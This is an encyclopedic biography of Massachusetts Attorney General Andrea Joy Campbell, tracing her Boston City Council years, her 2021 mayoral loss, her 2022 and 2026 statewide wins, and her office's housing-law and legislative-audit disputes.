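# Andrea Joy Campbell: From Boston City Council President to Massachusetts Attorney General

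## What did Campbell do before and during her years on the Boston City Council?

Andrea Joy Campbell (born June 11, 1982) is an American lawyer and Democratic politician who has served as Attorney General of Massachusetts since January 18, 2023. She is the first Black woman to hold the office, and she ran for a second term in 2026. Before becoming attorney general, she served on the Boston City Council from January 2016 to January 2022, including two years as its president, and ran for mayor in 2021 and lost.

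The council is fairly weak. Its thirteen members, nine elected by district and four by the whole city, serve two-year terms with no term limits. They approve the city budget, hold hearings and pass ordinances, which are local laws. But Boston has a strong-mayor government, in which the mayor runs the city departments and can veto what the council passes. A councilor whose idea the mayor dislikes can often do little more than argue for it in public.

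An attorney general (AG) has more freedom to act. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, in *Andrea Joy Campbell*, describes the AG as the state's chief lawyer and law enforcement officer. Voters elect the AG separately from the governor to four-year terms, with no term limit. Unlike the President of the United States, who picks the federal attorney general, the Massachusetts governor does not choose the AG.

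### Education and legal work

Campbell attended five Boston public schools. In a 2020 profile in the Princeton Alumni Weekly, she credited her path to a teacher who noticed her and a school that then moved her into an advanced class. That led to Boston Latin School, a public school with competitive admissions, where she graduated in 2000. Her twin brother, Andre, ended up in schools with fewer resources, which suspended or expelled him more often. She says the question of how twins from one city could have such different lives has driven her work since.

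Campbell entered Princeton planning to major in math, but switched to sociology after her father died suddenly in her sophomore year. She also kept taking courses in Judaic studies, and wrote her senior thesis on relations between Black and Jewish people in cities. After graduating in 2004, she worked for two years as a paralegal at a maritime law firm in New York, unsure whether she wanted to be a lawyer. She told the chairman of Proskauer, her old firm, in its *Boston Alumni Reunion* (2024) that she chose law school because members of her family had been incarcerated. Her father had been in prison for the first eight years of her life, and her mother had died in a car accident on the way to visit him there. Campbell received her law degree from the UCLA School of Law in 2009.

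She then held four legal jobs in about five years. She began the first in 2010, according to The Scope's *A look at Healey-endorsed AG candidate Andrea Campbell's compelling grassroots campaign*. It was at the EdLaw Project, a nonprofit in the Roxbury neighborhood, where she gave students and their parents free legal help on matters such as school discipline and special education. After a year she moved to Proskauer Rose, a large commercial firm, where she spent 2011 and 2012 advising employers in Boston and New York on labor relations and employment law.

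Andre died in 2012, at 29, while awaiting trial in state custody. He had scleroderma, an autoimmune disease, and Campbell says he did not get adequate treatment. Among his belongings she found a grievance form requesting medical care, which had been returned to him with instructions to fill out a different form. She says in NYU Law's *In Abrams Lecture, Massachusetts AG Andrea Joy Campbell recalls unusual path* that his death made her leave Proskauer for public work in Boston.

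Sources disagree about Campbell's title in her next job, at the Metropolitan Area Planning Council, a regional agency that serves 101 cities and towns in and around Boston. The Attorney General's Office calls her "General Counsel", as does *Andrea Campbell*, a page by the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). When she entered the 2022 race, the Boston public broadcaster GBH reported that she had been interim general counsel for three months, and Ballotpedia's *Andrea Joy Campbell* also has "interim". The interim version is better supported. The two pages that omit "interim" share whole sentences, and NAAG's still has her "running for Attorney General", so both appear to come from the same campaign text. Neither gives dates for the job. The dates of her other jobs also suggest a short stint, since she was still at Proskauer in 2012 and in the governor's office in 2013.

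Campbell was deputy legal counsel to Governor Deval Patrick, a Democrat, for about a year. She worked on education and transportation, among other issues, and left in 2014 to run for the Boston City Council.

### The 2015 race in District 4

District 4 includes large parts of Dorchester and Mattapan and parts of Roslindale and Jamaica Plain. Charles Yancey, the council's longest-serving member, had held the seat since the city created the district and was in his sixteenth term. Campbell had never run for office.

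Yancey ran on his record of securing public buildings for the district. In WBUR's *Political Newcomer Gives Longest-Serving City Councilor Competition For District 4 Seat* (2015), he recalled getting a police station built after the mayor at the time had refused it. His record also included a new library and two community centers. Campbell campaigned less on policy than on better constituent services, meaning help with residents' everyday dealings with the city, and her campaign knocked on more than 20,000 doors. She also talked about her own experience of poverty and prison visits.

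Campbell had much more money than Yancey. The Dorchester Reporter (2015), a neighborhood newspaper, reported that she raised just over $189,000 in the year before the vote. Yancey objected that some of it came from people who lived outside the district and had clashed with him at City Hall. Campbell replied that donations from residents were rising as they got to know her. Her endorsers included the editorial pages of the Boston Globe and the Boston Herald, several unions, and Maura Healey, the attorney general she later succeeded.

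Campbell led Yancey by a wide margin, 57.9 percent to 33.9, in the September preliminary election, the nonpartisan first round that sends two candidates on to the general election. On November 3 she won the general election by 4,311 votes to 2,701, or 61.3 percent to 38.4, according to Ballotpedia's *Charles C. Yancey*.

Campbell won clearly on a very low turnout. GBH's *After City Council Defeat, Yancey Vows To Keep Working* (2015) put her spending at about $42 per vote and Yancey's at about $14. Some of Yancey's supporters doubted that she had earned the seat. Gloria Fox, a state representative, told reporters she knew of no significant work Campbell had done for the community. That was a fair criticism of a first-time candidate who had worked mostly in law offices, though her year at EdLaw partly counters it. Campbell became the second person, and the first woman, to represent District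 4.

### Council president, 2018 to 2020

In her first term, Campbell chaired the public safety committee and expanded its scope to include criminal justice, so it could address solitary confinement and the return of prisoners to the city. In 2017, she secured the city's first budget line for youth development programs, according to the City of Boston's *Andrea Campbell*. She won re-election unopposed that November.

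On January 1, 2018, her colleagues unanimously elected her council president. The Dorchester Reporter's *It's a wrap for Campbell as next council president* called the role "largely symbolic". The president runs the meetings, has a bigger office budget, decides who sits on which committee, and becomes acting mayor if the mayor leaves office early.

She was the first Black woman to serve as council president. Proskauer's page about her wrongly calls her the council's "first black President". The City of Boston credits Bruce Bolling, who was president in 1986 and 1987, as the first Black person in the role. Yancey, whom she had defeated, had also been president, in 2001.

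At the start of her presidency, Campbell told colleagues that the council would work with Mayor Marty Walsh but also "challenge the status quo", according to the Dorchester Reporter (2018). She took the members through their first training on racial equity. Unusually for a president, she stayed on as vice-chair of the public safety committee, because she still wanted to pursue a civilian police review board and a more diverse police force.

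### What she proposed, and what passed

Campbell's first big measure, and her most successful, was a proposal that Boston adopt the Community Preservation Act, a 2000 state law that lets a city or town add a surcharge to property tax and spend the money on affordable housing, open space and historic preservation. Boston voters had turned it down in 2001. In February 2016, weeks after taking her seat, she and at-large councilor Michael Flaherty introduced the Boston City Council's *Order Accepting the Provisions of the Massachusetts Community Preservation Act* (2016). In May the council voted 12–1 to put the question on the November ballot.

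The 1 percent surcharge applied to both homes and businesses. The first $100,000 of a home's assessed value was exempt, as were low-income homeowners and older owners on low or moderate incomes. Fort Point Boston (2016) reported early projections that the average homeowner would pay $23. The City of Boston's official count, *Question 5* (2016), shows that 73.75 percent voted yes. Campbell's official biography says the act still raises over $20 million a year and calls it "her first piece of legislation." That phrase slightly overstates her role. The legislature had written the law sixteen years earlier, and Campbell co-sponsored Boston's adoption of it and campaigned for the vote. Mayor Walsh enthusiastically backed the surcharge, according to the Dorchester Reporter's *City Council okays property tax surcharge for housing, parks, preservation*.

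He did not support her on the inspector general. In 2019, while president, Campbell proposed a city office to investigate complaints of waste, mismanagement and corruption in any department. The proposal followed a bribery case in which a former employee of the city's planning agency had agreed to plead guilty to taking $50,000 to help with a zoning waiver. At the first hearing, Campbell said that the ordinance was "not meant to be reactionary" and that the city's workforce was dedicated, according to the Dorchester Reporter's *Campbell proposal for city IG gets mixed reviews at hearing*. By December she was arguing more bluntly that such an office could have caught the corruption, according to Fort Point Boston (2019). She also argued that the city was already paying for this work, since it kept hiring outside investigators.

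The proposed inspector general drew two main objections. The Finance Commission, an existing Boston watchdog, told the council that it could do the same job. Michelle Wu, Campbell's predecessor as council president, worried that the mayor would appoint the inspector general directly, according to The Scope's *Boston City Council Meeting Dec 11 2019* (2019). Wu's objection was harder to answer, because an inspector general who owed the job to the mayor would have a conflict of interest when investigating City Hall.

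The council rejected the ordinance 9–4 on December 11, 2019. Only Lydia Edwards, Kim Janey and Matt O'Malley voted with Campbell, according to the Dorchester Reporter's *Council rejects Campbell's inspector general proposal*. Wu, Flaherty and Annissa Essaibi George were among the nine who voted against it. In 2024, all thirteen councilors put their names to the Boston City Council's *An Ordinance Establishing the Office of Inspector General*, which repeats Campbell's argument about costly outside counsel. One of the thirteen, Ed Flynn, had voted no in 2019.

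Campbell also wanted councilors to serve four years instead of two, arguing that longer terms would make the council more effective and strengthen it in city government. The change required state approval, which Boston had to request through a home-rule petition. The council passed her petition 11–2, but the change never took effect. In a separate petition, she proposed filling vacant at-large seats by special election instead of giving them to the runner-up from the previous election. Campbell denied that the proposal was aimed at Althea Garrison, who had just joined the council as a runner-up.

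Campbell spent more time on policing than on any other issue, with mixed results. In June 2020, days after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, she released a plan for Boston that included a ban on chokeholds, the removal of police from schools, and a civilian review board independent of the department, with subpoena power. She said she would "absolutely" move $60 million from police overtime to community organizations, an idea she carried into her run for mayor. That June, the council passed Walsh's $3.61 billion operating budget. Campbell was one of five councilors who voted against it, arguing that it did too little about racial inequality.

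In July she proposed an ordinance to create the review board, but the council did not adopt it. Later that year the council approved a different ordinance, which Walsh signed. It set up a police accountability office with a civilian review board and a panel to oversee internal affairs, which was roughly what Campbell had asked for. When Yancey ran against her in 2015, he had already named a civilian review board and police body cameras as unfinished business, and Campbell went on to push for both.

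Campbell and fellow councilor Ricardo Arroyo wrote an ordinance restricting how Boston police could use crowd-control weapons. The council passed it in December 2020, but Mayor Walsh vetoed it in January 2021. Walsh left office in March, and Kim Janey, who had followed Campbell as council president, became acting mayor. The council passed a second version in May, and Janey signed it.

Campbell also used her power as a committee chair. In April 2021, when she was again chairing the public safety committee, she refused to advance $1.2 million in grants for the police department as part of a push for answers about racial disparities. The patrol officers' union attacked her on social media. She responded that the union had said almost nothing about child abuse accusations against its former president.

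### Charter schools

Campbell was to the left of the mayor on most of these issues. The exception was charter schools, which are publicly funded but not controlled by the local school district, and progressives held her position against her. In 2016, a statewide ballot question proposed allowing more charter schools. The council passed a resolution opposing the proposal 11–2, with Campbell voting against the resolution. Massachusetts voters then rejected the proposal by a wide margin.

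Teachers' unions and progressive activists criticized her for it, and an attack ad raised the issue again in the 2021 mayoral race. *Mayor Walsh issues statements on ballot questions 2 and 5* (City of Boston, 2016), released after the vote, gives the main opposing argument, that more charter schools would cost money and nobody had found a steady source of funding.

Although Campbell supported charter schools, she said on the night she won her seat that she wanted to improve the city's own schools so that fewer parents would choose charter and parochial ones, according to GBH's *Andrea Campbell's Victory Over Yancey Brings New Blood To Boston City Council* (2015). In 2019 she published a 16-page plan to give individual schools more say over curriculum and programs and to hold the central office accountable for results. These positions are compatible if one thinks parents should have alternatives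 while the district schools improve. Her critics worried that charters drain money from the district schools that need to improve.

Looking back in late 2021 in the Dorchester Reporter's *Campbell cites 'electoral partnership' as key for her in representing District 4*, she talked less about ordinances than about smaller things, such as slower traffic on side streets and the district's vacant lots. She had assumed that absentee landlords owned the lots, but most belonged to the city, and it took her office some time to get the housing department to prioritize them. She complained of "meeting after meeting" in which nothing got done. By then she had given up her seat and spent the year running for mayor, because she could not get much further without that office.

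## How did she lose the 2021 race for mayor and then win two statewide elections?

### The 2021 race for mayor

Campbell launched her campaign for mayor on September 24, 2020, from her childhood home in Roxbury. In her launch video, she said every neighborhood deserved "real change and a real chance." Michelle Wu had entered the race earlier that month. Marty Walsh, who had opposed several of Campbell's proposals, was still mayor.

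After Walsh left in March 2021, Kim Janey became acting mayor and ran for a full term. Annissa Essaibi George also ran. The four leading candidates had all served on the council together.

Campbell proposed moving $50 million, ten percent of the police budget, to public health, economic justice and youth programs. She also wanted to remove the 125 school resource officers from Boston's public schools and spend the money on mental health specialists. In 2020 she had talked about a larger cut, $60 million from police overtime alone.

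Campbell tried to set herself apart from Janey by criticizing her on policing and COVID-19. She held press conferences urging Janey to release legal documents about a police scandal and to cut the police budget further. She also attacked the police department's promotion exams as biased. Janey first defended the exams, then changed her mind, and Campbell faulted her for taking so long. In early August, Campbell called on Janey to make many businesses ask customers for proof of vaccination, and she said Janey had waited too long to require vaccines for city workers.

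Campbell and Janey had often agreed. Janey had been one of only three colleagues to vote for Campbell's proposal for an inspector general, and in 2021 the two proposed an ordinance to stop almost all Boston employers from running credit checks on job applicants. Campbell's case against Janey was therefore more about speed and openness than goals.

The Boston Globe's editorial board endorsed Campbell, as it had in her first council race. But her support for charter schools again caused her trouble. Super PACs are political groups that can raise unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. One tied to the hospitality workers' union UNITE HERE Local 26 backed Janey and ran a radio ad linking Campbell to "special interests that want to take money from our schools" and give it to schools that discriminate against children with special needs. The ad alluded to a super PAC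 supporting Campbell that had taken money from wealthy charter school supporters, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings.

Campbell objected to her portrayal in the ad and urged Janey to disavow it. Janey did not, and her campaign manager called Campbell a hypocrite. The ad had a fair point about the donors, since Campbell's position on charters was on the record and voters could reasonably want to know who was paying to help her. But she could not legally direct that group, any more than Janey could direct the union's. The line about special needs was also harsh, given that Campbell had spent a year at EdLaw helping families with special education.

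Boston held the preliminary election on September 14, 2021. Wu, with 36,060 votes, and Essaibi George, with 24,268, advanced to the final. Campbell came third with 21,299 votes, 2,969 behind Essaibi George, and Janey, the acting mayor, came fourth with 21,047. Campbell and Janey together had 42,346 votes, more than Wu, but either might still have missed the final if the other had not run, since their voters may have had different second choices. Wu won the final in November.

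### The 2022 Democratic nomination

Within months, a statewide office opened up when Maura Healey ran for governor instead of seeking a third term as attorney general. Campbell ran for the Democratic nomination for attorney general against Shannon Liss-Riordan, a labor lawyer who had run for the US Senate, and Quentin Palfrey, a former deputy general counsel at the US Department of Commerce who had been the party's nominee for lieutenant governor in 2018.

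Campbell started well ahead, probably in part because the mayoral race had made her better known. A January 2022 poll by the MassINC Polling Group for a Democratic client put her at 31 percent, Liss-Riordan at 3 and Palfrey at 2. More than half of voters were undecided.

The Democrats held their state convention on June 4. Delegates there choose whom the party endorses, but voters decide the nomination in the September primary.

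| Vote | Campbell | Palfrey | Liss-Riordan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention, first round | 1,622 (39.2%) | 1,605 (38.8%) | 906 (21.9%) |
| Convention, second round | 1,631 (46%) | 1,920 (54%) | not in this round |
| Primary, September 6 | 365,362 (50.1%) | 115,200 (15.8%) | 248,648 (34.1%) |

Campbell led the first round by 17 votes, but nobody had a majority, so she and Palfrey went to a second round. She gained nine votes and Palfrey gained 315, which won him the endorsement. The total number of votes fell by 582, which suggests that most of Liss-Riordan's delegates either moved to Palfrey or did not vote again.

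Even with the endorsement, Palfrey had only 4 percent in one poll in early August and 11 percent in two later that month. Liss-Riordan was catching up with Campbell, who had led her by 30 percent to 11 in UMass Lowell's April poll. By late August, Campbell's lead in the same pollster's survey had shrunk to 32 percent to 30, and a UMass Amherst poll a few days later showed Liss-Riordan ahead by one point.

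Liss-Riordan presented herself as a lawyer who had spent her career suing large companies on behalf of workers. This was a strong argument because much of an attorney general's job is deciding whom to sue. Campbell had less courtroom experience and had advised employers at Proskauer, but she had worked in city and state government. Her campaign focused on abortion rights, stronger gun laws, community-run crime prevention, and police accountability.

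Liss-Riordan had more money, having put millions of dollars of her own into the race, but more of the state's leading Democrats backed Campbell. Healey endorsed her, as she had in 2015, and so did Senator Ed Markey, Representative Ayanna Pressley and the leaders of both chambers of the state legislature. The Planned Parenthood Advocacy Fund of Massachusetts and EMILY's List, which backs Democratic women who support abortion rights, also endorsed her.

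Liss-Riordan's best-known supporter was Senator Elizabeth Warren. Most of the unions that took sides also backed Liss-Riordan, including the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, the state's main labor federation, although the state council of the Service Employees International Union backed Campbell. Wu and Janey, who had both run against Campbell for mayor, endorsed Liss-Riordan.

Palfrey dropped out shortly before the primary, too late to take his name off the ballot, and endorsed Campbell. Some of his supporters switched to Liss-Riordan instead, including the progressive group Our Revolution Massachusetts, a state senator, a state representative and a Newton city councilor.

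The primary was less close than the last polls. The Associated Press called it for Campbell at 9:48 p.m., with about a quarter of the votes counted, according to *Andrea Campbell defeats Shannon Liss-Riordan in Dem. AG race* (2022). WHDH's *Andrea Campbell wins Democratic attorney general nomination* reported that she told supporters in Quincy, "For all those who have felt unseen, this victory's for you."

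Campbell won by 16 points. Between a quarter and a third of voters had been undecided in the late August polls, so those polls were weak evidence of the outcome. Palfrey's exit may have helped her, but it can't account for the win. If all 115,200 people who still voted for him had chosen Liss-Riordan instead, Campbell would have won by 1,514 votes.

### The 2022 general election and her pledges

The Republican nominee was Jay McMahon, a lawyer who had lost to Healey in 2018. The state party announced his candidacy, and he had no opponent in the primary. No Republican had held the office since Elliot Richardson left it in 1969 (WBUR, 2022). McMahon campaigned for freedom of speech and investigations of election fraud, and against vaccine and mask mandates and "sanctuary cities", which limit their cooperation with federal immigration enforcement.

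Campbell made abortion a central issue. In June 2022 the US Supreme Court had overturned *Roe v. Wade*, ending the federal right to abortion and leaving the matter largely to the states. Abortion remained legal in Massachusetts, but patients and doctors there could face legal trouble from states that banned it. Campbell promised to set up a reproductive justice unit in the attorney general's office.

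She also promised to hold police accountable, a continuation of her work on the council. She called for an end to qualified immunity, a legal doctrine that shields police and other officials from many civil suits over rights violations. Critics of the doctrine argue that people whose rights an officer has violated often have no way to get compensation. Defenders say that officers who must make quick decisions should not have to fear being sued over each one.

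Campbell had more control over some of these pledges than others. An attorney general can create a unit by reorganizing her own staff, but abolishing qualified immunity would take new legislation or a change in how the courts rule. That pledge therefore amounted to a promise to argue for abolition.

On November 8, Campbell beat McMahon by 1,539,624 votes to 908,608, or 62.85 percent to 37.09. She became the first Black woman to win a statewide election in Massachusetts. The Democratic primary had been the harder contest, as is normal in a state where Democrats had held the office for more than fifty years.

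### Re-election in 2026

Campbell announced her bid for a second term on October 21, 2025, in a park in the South End, near where she grew up. She ran on her lawsuits against the Trump administration, nearly 40 by her count, and on consumer protection, citing her office's work on wage theft and rising utility bills and its suits against Meta and TikTok over young people's mental health. She told supporters she loved the job and wanted to stay in it, according to GBH's *Massachusetts AG Andrea Campbell announces reelection bid* (2025).

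Campbell had moved to Dartmouth, on the state's south coast, the year before, and people wondered whether she wanted the congressional seat held by Bill Keating, a fellow Democrat, rather than another term as attorney general. When asked, she said she had a "great relationship" with Keating and went back to talking about re-election. Her campaign had $577,000 in the bank and no opponent yet, according to MASSterList's *Andrea Campbell's next step* (2025).

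Her opponent was Michael Walsh, a Lynnfield lawyer (not the former mayor). He had practiced for about 15 years and had often represented Republicans in election cases. In *Daring to Run*, Drysdale mentions one case he lost, a challenge to mail-in voting on behalf of the state party's chairman and others. The Republican convention nominated him on April 25, 2026.

Walsh built his campaign on two disputes in which Campbell had made enemies. In 2024, 72 percent of voters had approved a law letting the state auditor audit the legislature. Both Republicans and the auditor, Diana DiZoglio, a Democrat like Campbell, accused Campbell's office of keeping the dispute out of court. Walsh made a simple promise that was popular well beyond his own party. He said his first act would be to sign a one-page letter empowering the auditor to enforce the audit, Stolz reported in *Mike Walsh Outlines AG Agenda,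 Backs Legislative Audit and Challenges MBTA Communities*.

His other issue was the MBTA Communities Act, a 2021 state law that requires towns served by Greater Boston's transit system to have a zoning district where developers can build multi-family housing without special permission. Campbell had sued several towns that did not comply. Walsh was helping towns fight the law in court and argued that zoning was a local matter. A sympathetic article, the Winthrop Transcript's *Walsh earns GOP nomination for Massachusetts AG office* (2026), described the law as forcing towns to accept "ultra high-density" building. His supporters there called it state overreach.

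Walsh nearly missed the ballot. A candidate for attorney general needs 10,000 certified signatures, and Adam Roof, the executive director of the state Democratic Party, filed an objection alleging that some of Walsh's were fraudulent and that he fell short without them. The Daily Hampshire Gazette (2026) reported that the State Ballot Law Commission ruled him ineligible in June.

Superior Court Judge Jeffrey Karp reversed that decision on July 10. He wrote that there was "substantial evidence in the record of voter fraud", but ruled that the commission had no power to hear Roof's objection because Roof had not sent it by certified mail, as the law required. Three days later Justice Frank Gaziano of the Supreme Judicial Court (SJC), the state's highest court, agreed, according to GBH's *SJC upholds Walsh's spot on ballot, Manning Martin case still pending* (2026). Walsh got back on the ballot,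 though neither judge found that he had enough valid signatures.

Neither Campbell nor Walsh had an opponent on the primary ballot. Campbell led by 24 and 26 points in two October polls. On November 3, 2026, she won the general election by 1,758,655 votes to 907,846, or 65.89 percent to 34.02 percent.

Walsh received only 762 fewer votes than McMahon had four years earlier, while Campbell gained about 219,000. The totals show no sign that she lost support over the audit or the zoning law. Voters also re-elected fellow Democrat DiZoglio, who had campaigned on auditing the legislature, according to WSAR's *Mass. Voters Returning Four Statewide Democratic Officials to Beacon Hill*. Campbell and DiZoglio began their next terms on opposite sides of the audit dispute.

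## What has she done with the attorney general's office since January 2023?

Campbell began by reorganizing her staff around her campaign promises. On April 4, 2023, she asked the legislature to fund new units for reproductive justice, elder justice, gun violence prevention and police accountability. The first three opened before the end of the year, but the police accountability unit was still only a pledge at the start of 2024.

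### The new units

Campbell first created the Elder Justice Unit, in August 2023, using existing resources, according to the legal news site Regulatory Oversight (2023). Mary Freeley, deputy chief of the office's health care and fair competition bureau, became its head. The unit brings cases over the abuse, neglect and exploitation of older people, pushes for new laws, and teaches residents about their rights.

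In October Campbell opened the Reproductive Justice Unit and named Sapna Khatri, a reproductive justice lawyer, to run it. The unit covers postpartum and gender-affirming care as well as abortion, according to *What to know about the AG's new reproductive justice unit* (2023). Within nine months, according to Ms. Magazine's *Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Campbell* (2024), Campbell had helped create a legal hotline on abortion and put into practice the state's shield law, which protects abortion providers from legal action by states that ban the procedure. Her staff also worked on racial and other disparities in maternal health and acted against crisis pregnancy centers, which try to talk women out of abortions. The magazine openly admires Campbell, and its list is better evidence of what the unit was doing than of how well it worked.

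The Gun Violence Prevention Unit followed in November. Campbell hired its first director, Christine Doktor, from Everytown Law, which litigates for stricter gun laws. Earlier that year, Campbell had talked about explaining to people how to get a gun license, getting untraceable "ghost guns" off the street, and pursuing illegal sellers. GBH (2023) reported that the unit would also defend gun laws in court and support violence prevention by police and community groups. Massachusetts already requires safety training for a gun license and bans assault weapons, according to a JD Supra article on Campbell's strategic plan. Much of the unit's job is therefore to enforce and defend existing laws.

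In March 2024 Campbell proposed a further unit, for housing affordability.

### Her retreat on qualified immunity

Within months of taking office, Campbell backed away from her pledge to end qualified immunity, which protects police officers from many civil suits. She said she still personally opposed the doctrine, but that campaigning against it would hurt the working relationship her office needs with law enforcement.

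She gave up the part of the promise that was within her power, which was to lobby legislators and argue against the doctrine in public. Her reason is real, since state prosecutors depend on police officers for evidence and testimony. But prosecutors depended on the police just as much in 2022, when she made the promise, so she could have foreseen the problem.

She kept up some police oversight. In May 2023 she announced that her office was looking into allegations of racial bias in the Boston police gang unit and its database of suspected gang members. Such an investigation can also sour relations with the police, but it needs no new law, and she can start one without anyone's agreement.

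### Civil rights and the Trump administration

In October 2023, after the US Supreme Court ruled against race-based college admissions, Campbell and Governor Maura Healey issued guidelines that let Massachusetts colleges consider the experiences that had shaped an applicant, including experiences of race. That December, Campbell filed a civil rights suit against the National Socialist Club (NSC-131), a neo-Nazi group. She accused its members of disrupting drag queen story hours and intimidating hotels that sheltered migrants. New Hampshire's attorney general had sued the group earlier that year.

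From January 2025, the federal government became her most frequent opponent. When she announced her re-election bid in October 2025, nine months into President Trump's second term, she counted nearly 40 lawsuits filed against it, about one a week. Some aimed to keep federal money flowing to Massachusetts. Others defended birthright citizenship, the rule that nearly everyone born in the United States is a citizen, GBH reported.

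### Milton and the housing law

Within Massachusetts, Campbell's main target was local government. The MBTA Communities Act covers 177 cities and towns, according to Ouellette and DiMatteo of the Massachusetts Municipal Association. Each must have a multi-family zoning district "of reasonable size", but the act does not require anyone to build housing. The state set deadlines from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, depending on the community, and its housing agency wrote guidelines on what counted as compliance.

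In March 2023 Campbell warned that she might sue towns that ignored the law. Milton, just south of Boston, became the test case. It adopted a multi-family district in December 2023, but opponents forced a referendum, and in February 2024 about 54 percent of voters rejected the new zoning. In response, state officials said Milton no longer qualified for some grants. Campbell sued the town that same month, asking for a court order to make it comply.

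According to a summary by the law firm Sherin and Lodgen, Milton argued that the legislature had unconstitutionally given its lawmaking power to a state agency. The town said the attorney general had no authority to enforce the act, because the act already set a penalty, the loss of grants, and the state could impose no other. It also said the agency had skipped the legal procedure for issuing its guidelines.

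On January 8, 2025, the Supreme Judicial Court (SJC) rejected Milton's first two arguments, holding that the act is constitutional and that the attorney general can ask courts to enforce it. If losing grants were the only consequence, Chief Justice Kimberly Budd wrote, the mandate would become "a matter of fiscal choice" (GBH, 2025). But the court accepted Milton's third argument, that the guidelines were in effect regulations and the agency had not issued them properly. The act was therefore not "presently enforceable", according to WBUR's *SJC rules MBTA rezoning law is constitutional, 'enforceable,' if state redoes rollout* (2025).

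Both sides could claim a win. Goodwin (2025), the firm that represented Milton, stressed that the court had dismissed Campbell's suit, which did spare the town for the time being. For every other town, the first two holdings mattered more. The state could fix the guidelines by reissuing them with the right procedure, but it could not have fixed a ruling that the attorney general had no power to sue.

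The towns' argument for local control has some merit. Zoning shapes a town's streets, traffic and schools, and Milton's residents had voted on the question directly. Campbell answers that a local vote cannot exempt a town from state law. The housing shortage also crosses town lines. Massachusetts needs 222,000 more homes, according to a state plan cited in *The SJC Upholds State Effort to Increase Housing Production* (Chaffee, 2025), and each town has an incentive to let its neighbors build them. The court settled the legal question in Campbell's favor, but whether the state should override a local vote is a political question, and people in many towns still object. Campbell has since sued other towns.

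### The fight over auditing the legislature

Campbell's longest dispute was with another Democrat, State Auditor Diana DiZoglio, a former legislator who had often clashed with the leaders of both chambers. DiZoglio set out to audit the legislature in March 2023, but its leaders refused. That summer she asked Campbell to affirm that the auditor could proceed without their consent. DiZoglio wanted to examine the legislature's finances, pending bills, committee appointments and how each chamber adopts and suspends its rules.

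In a November 2, 2023 opinion from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2023), Campbell rejected DiZoglio's claim that she could audit the legislature. The audit law let the auditor examine "all departments, offices, commissions, institutions and activities" of the state. The main question was whether the legislature counted as a department, and Campbell gave several reasons why it did not. If "departments" meant whole branches of government, there would have been little point in listing offices and commissions as well. The law also had a separate term for the legislature, "the general court", and used it in the same sentence. The SJC had read similar lists narrowly in 1931 and 1978. Earlier auditors had also proposed bills to give themselves the power that DiZoglio said she already had.

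Campbell took no position on whether the auditor should have that power. She had already certified a ballot question that would grant it, and warned that the state constitution might still limit how the measure applied if it passed.

Voters approved it in November 2024. Within days DiZoglio demanded records from the legislature, and a week after that she asked Campbell to sue for them, although the law did not take effect until December 5. On January 3, 2025, she formally opened a new audit. Her requests covered four kinds of records for fiscal years 2021 to 2024:

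- each chamber's official budget
- any official audits of each chamber
- transactions involving money carried over from one year to the next
- financial settlements with current or former members and employees

Campbell neither approved the lawsuit nor refused it. Her staff asked DiZoglio which records she wanted, whom she planned to sue and on what legal basis, whether she had tried to negotiate, and whether she thought the constitution limited her audit. On February 10, 2026, fifteen months after her first request, DiZoglio sued the leaders of both chambers without Campbell's permission.

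Campbell asked the SJC to strike the suit, and her office represented the legislative leaders. On March 3 a single justice refused to appoint an outside lawyer for DiZoglio, saying she had cited no authority for it, WBUR (2026) reported. The case then went to the full court. At a May 6 hearing, Justice Scott Kafker told the two sides they were "stuck and not moving, and the people are waiting for an answer", according to State House News Service's *Campbell authorizing DiZoglio to secure counsel in audit law case* (2026). The next day the court gave Campbell 30 days to decide.

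On May 12, Campbell agreed to let DiZoglio sue over the four kinds of records with an outside lawyer. DiZoglio chose Shannon Liss-Riordan, whom Campbell had beaten in the 2022 primary. Liss-Riordan took the case for free. Under the terms in the letter from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), DiZoglio had to withdraw her first suit and file a narrower one. Campbell kept the right to tell the court her own view of legislative privilege, the constitutional protection for what legislators say and do in their work.

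#### Did Campbell shield the legislature?

An article on ArcaMax, a news syndication site, quoted the charge that Campbell had "acted in the Speaker's interest" when her duty was to the public. Auditor Diana DiZoglio accused her of playing "games". Campbell was more open to such criticism because her lawyers were defending the legislative leaders in court while DiZoglio's request was still pending before her office.

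Campbell's reply rests on a state law that puts the attorney general in charge of all the state's legal business. Legislators passed it in the late 1800s because officials kept taking contradictory positions in court. In her office's *Attorney General’s Emergency Motion to Strike the Complaint* (2026), her lawyers called the lawsuit "political theater" and argued that she could not set one policy for the state if officials sued each other whenever they liked. They also pointed out that a ruling on legislative privilege would affect district attorneys, the state ethics commission and perhaps every city council. They wrote that because DiZoglio would not say whether the constitution limited her, Campbell could not tell whether the state should back DiZoglio's case.

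The 2023 opinion holds up well, since DiZoglio's own predecessors had read the law the same way and she went to the voters to change it. Campbell's conduct in the fifteen months after the vote is harder to defend. DiZoglio's letter of January 2025 already included the four kinds of records over which Campbell approved a suit in May 2026. Campbell said the court had "forced some clarity", because DiZoglio had been unwilling to keep to those four. That is partly fair, since DiZoglio often talked in public about looking further and told CommonWealth Beacon even after the deal that she expected to ask for more. But Campbell could have offered the same limited permission a year earlier and let DiZoglio decide whether to accept it.

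Some evidence also suggests that Campbell does not simply defer to powerful Democrats. In June 2023 she advised state regulators to approve a much smaller 20-year purchase of offshore wind power than Healey wanted, because prices had risen. Disagreeing with Healey on this was less risky for her than fighting the people who write her office's budget.

In early 2026, the state's Trial Court and Appeals Court also cited her 2023 opinion when they refused to let DiZoglio audit the accessibility of their websites, according to State House News Service's *Trial Court, Appeals Court refuse auditor’s website accessibility audit* (2026).

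#### Where the case stands

The Senate handed over records in all four categories in June 2026 but reserved its right to argue that the audit law is unconstitutional. It then asked Superior Court Judge David Deakin to dismiss its part of the case as moot. Deakin suggested at a November hearing that he might settle the constitutional question first, according to the Athol Daily News' *‘You can’t have your cake and eat it too,’ judge tells Senate* (2026).

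The House kept fighting, but in early December Deakin doubted its claim that producing financial records would intrude on its legislative authority. Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Judge skeptical of House audit arguments, but unsure he can force compliance* (2026) reported that he was also unsure a court could make legislators comply. Campbell's lawyers had raised the same problem in February, so their caution was more than an excuse for delay.

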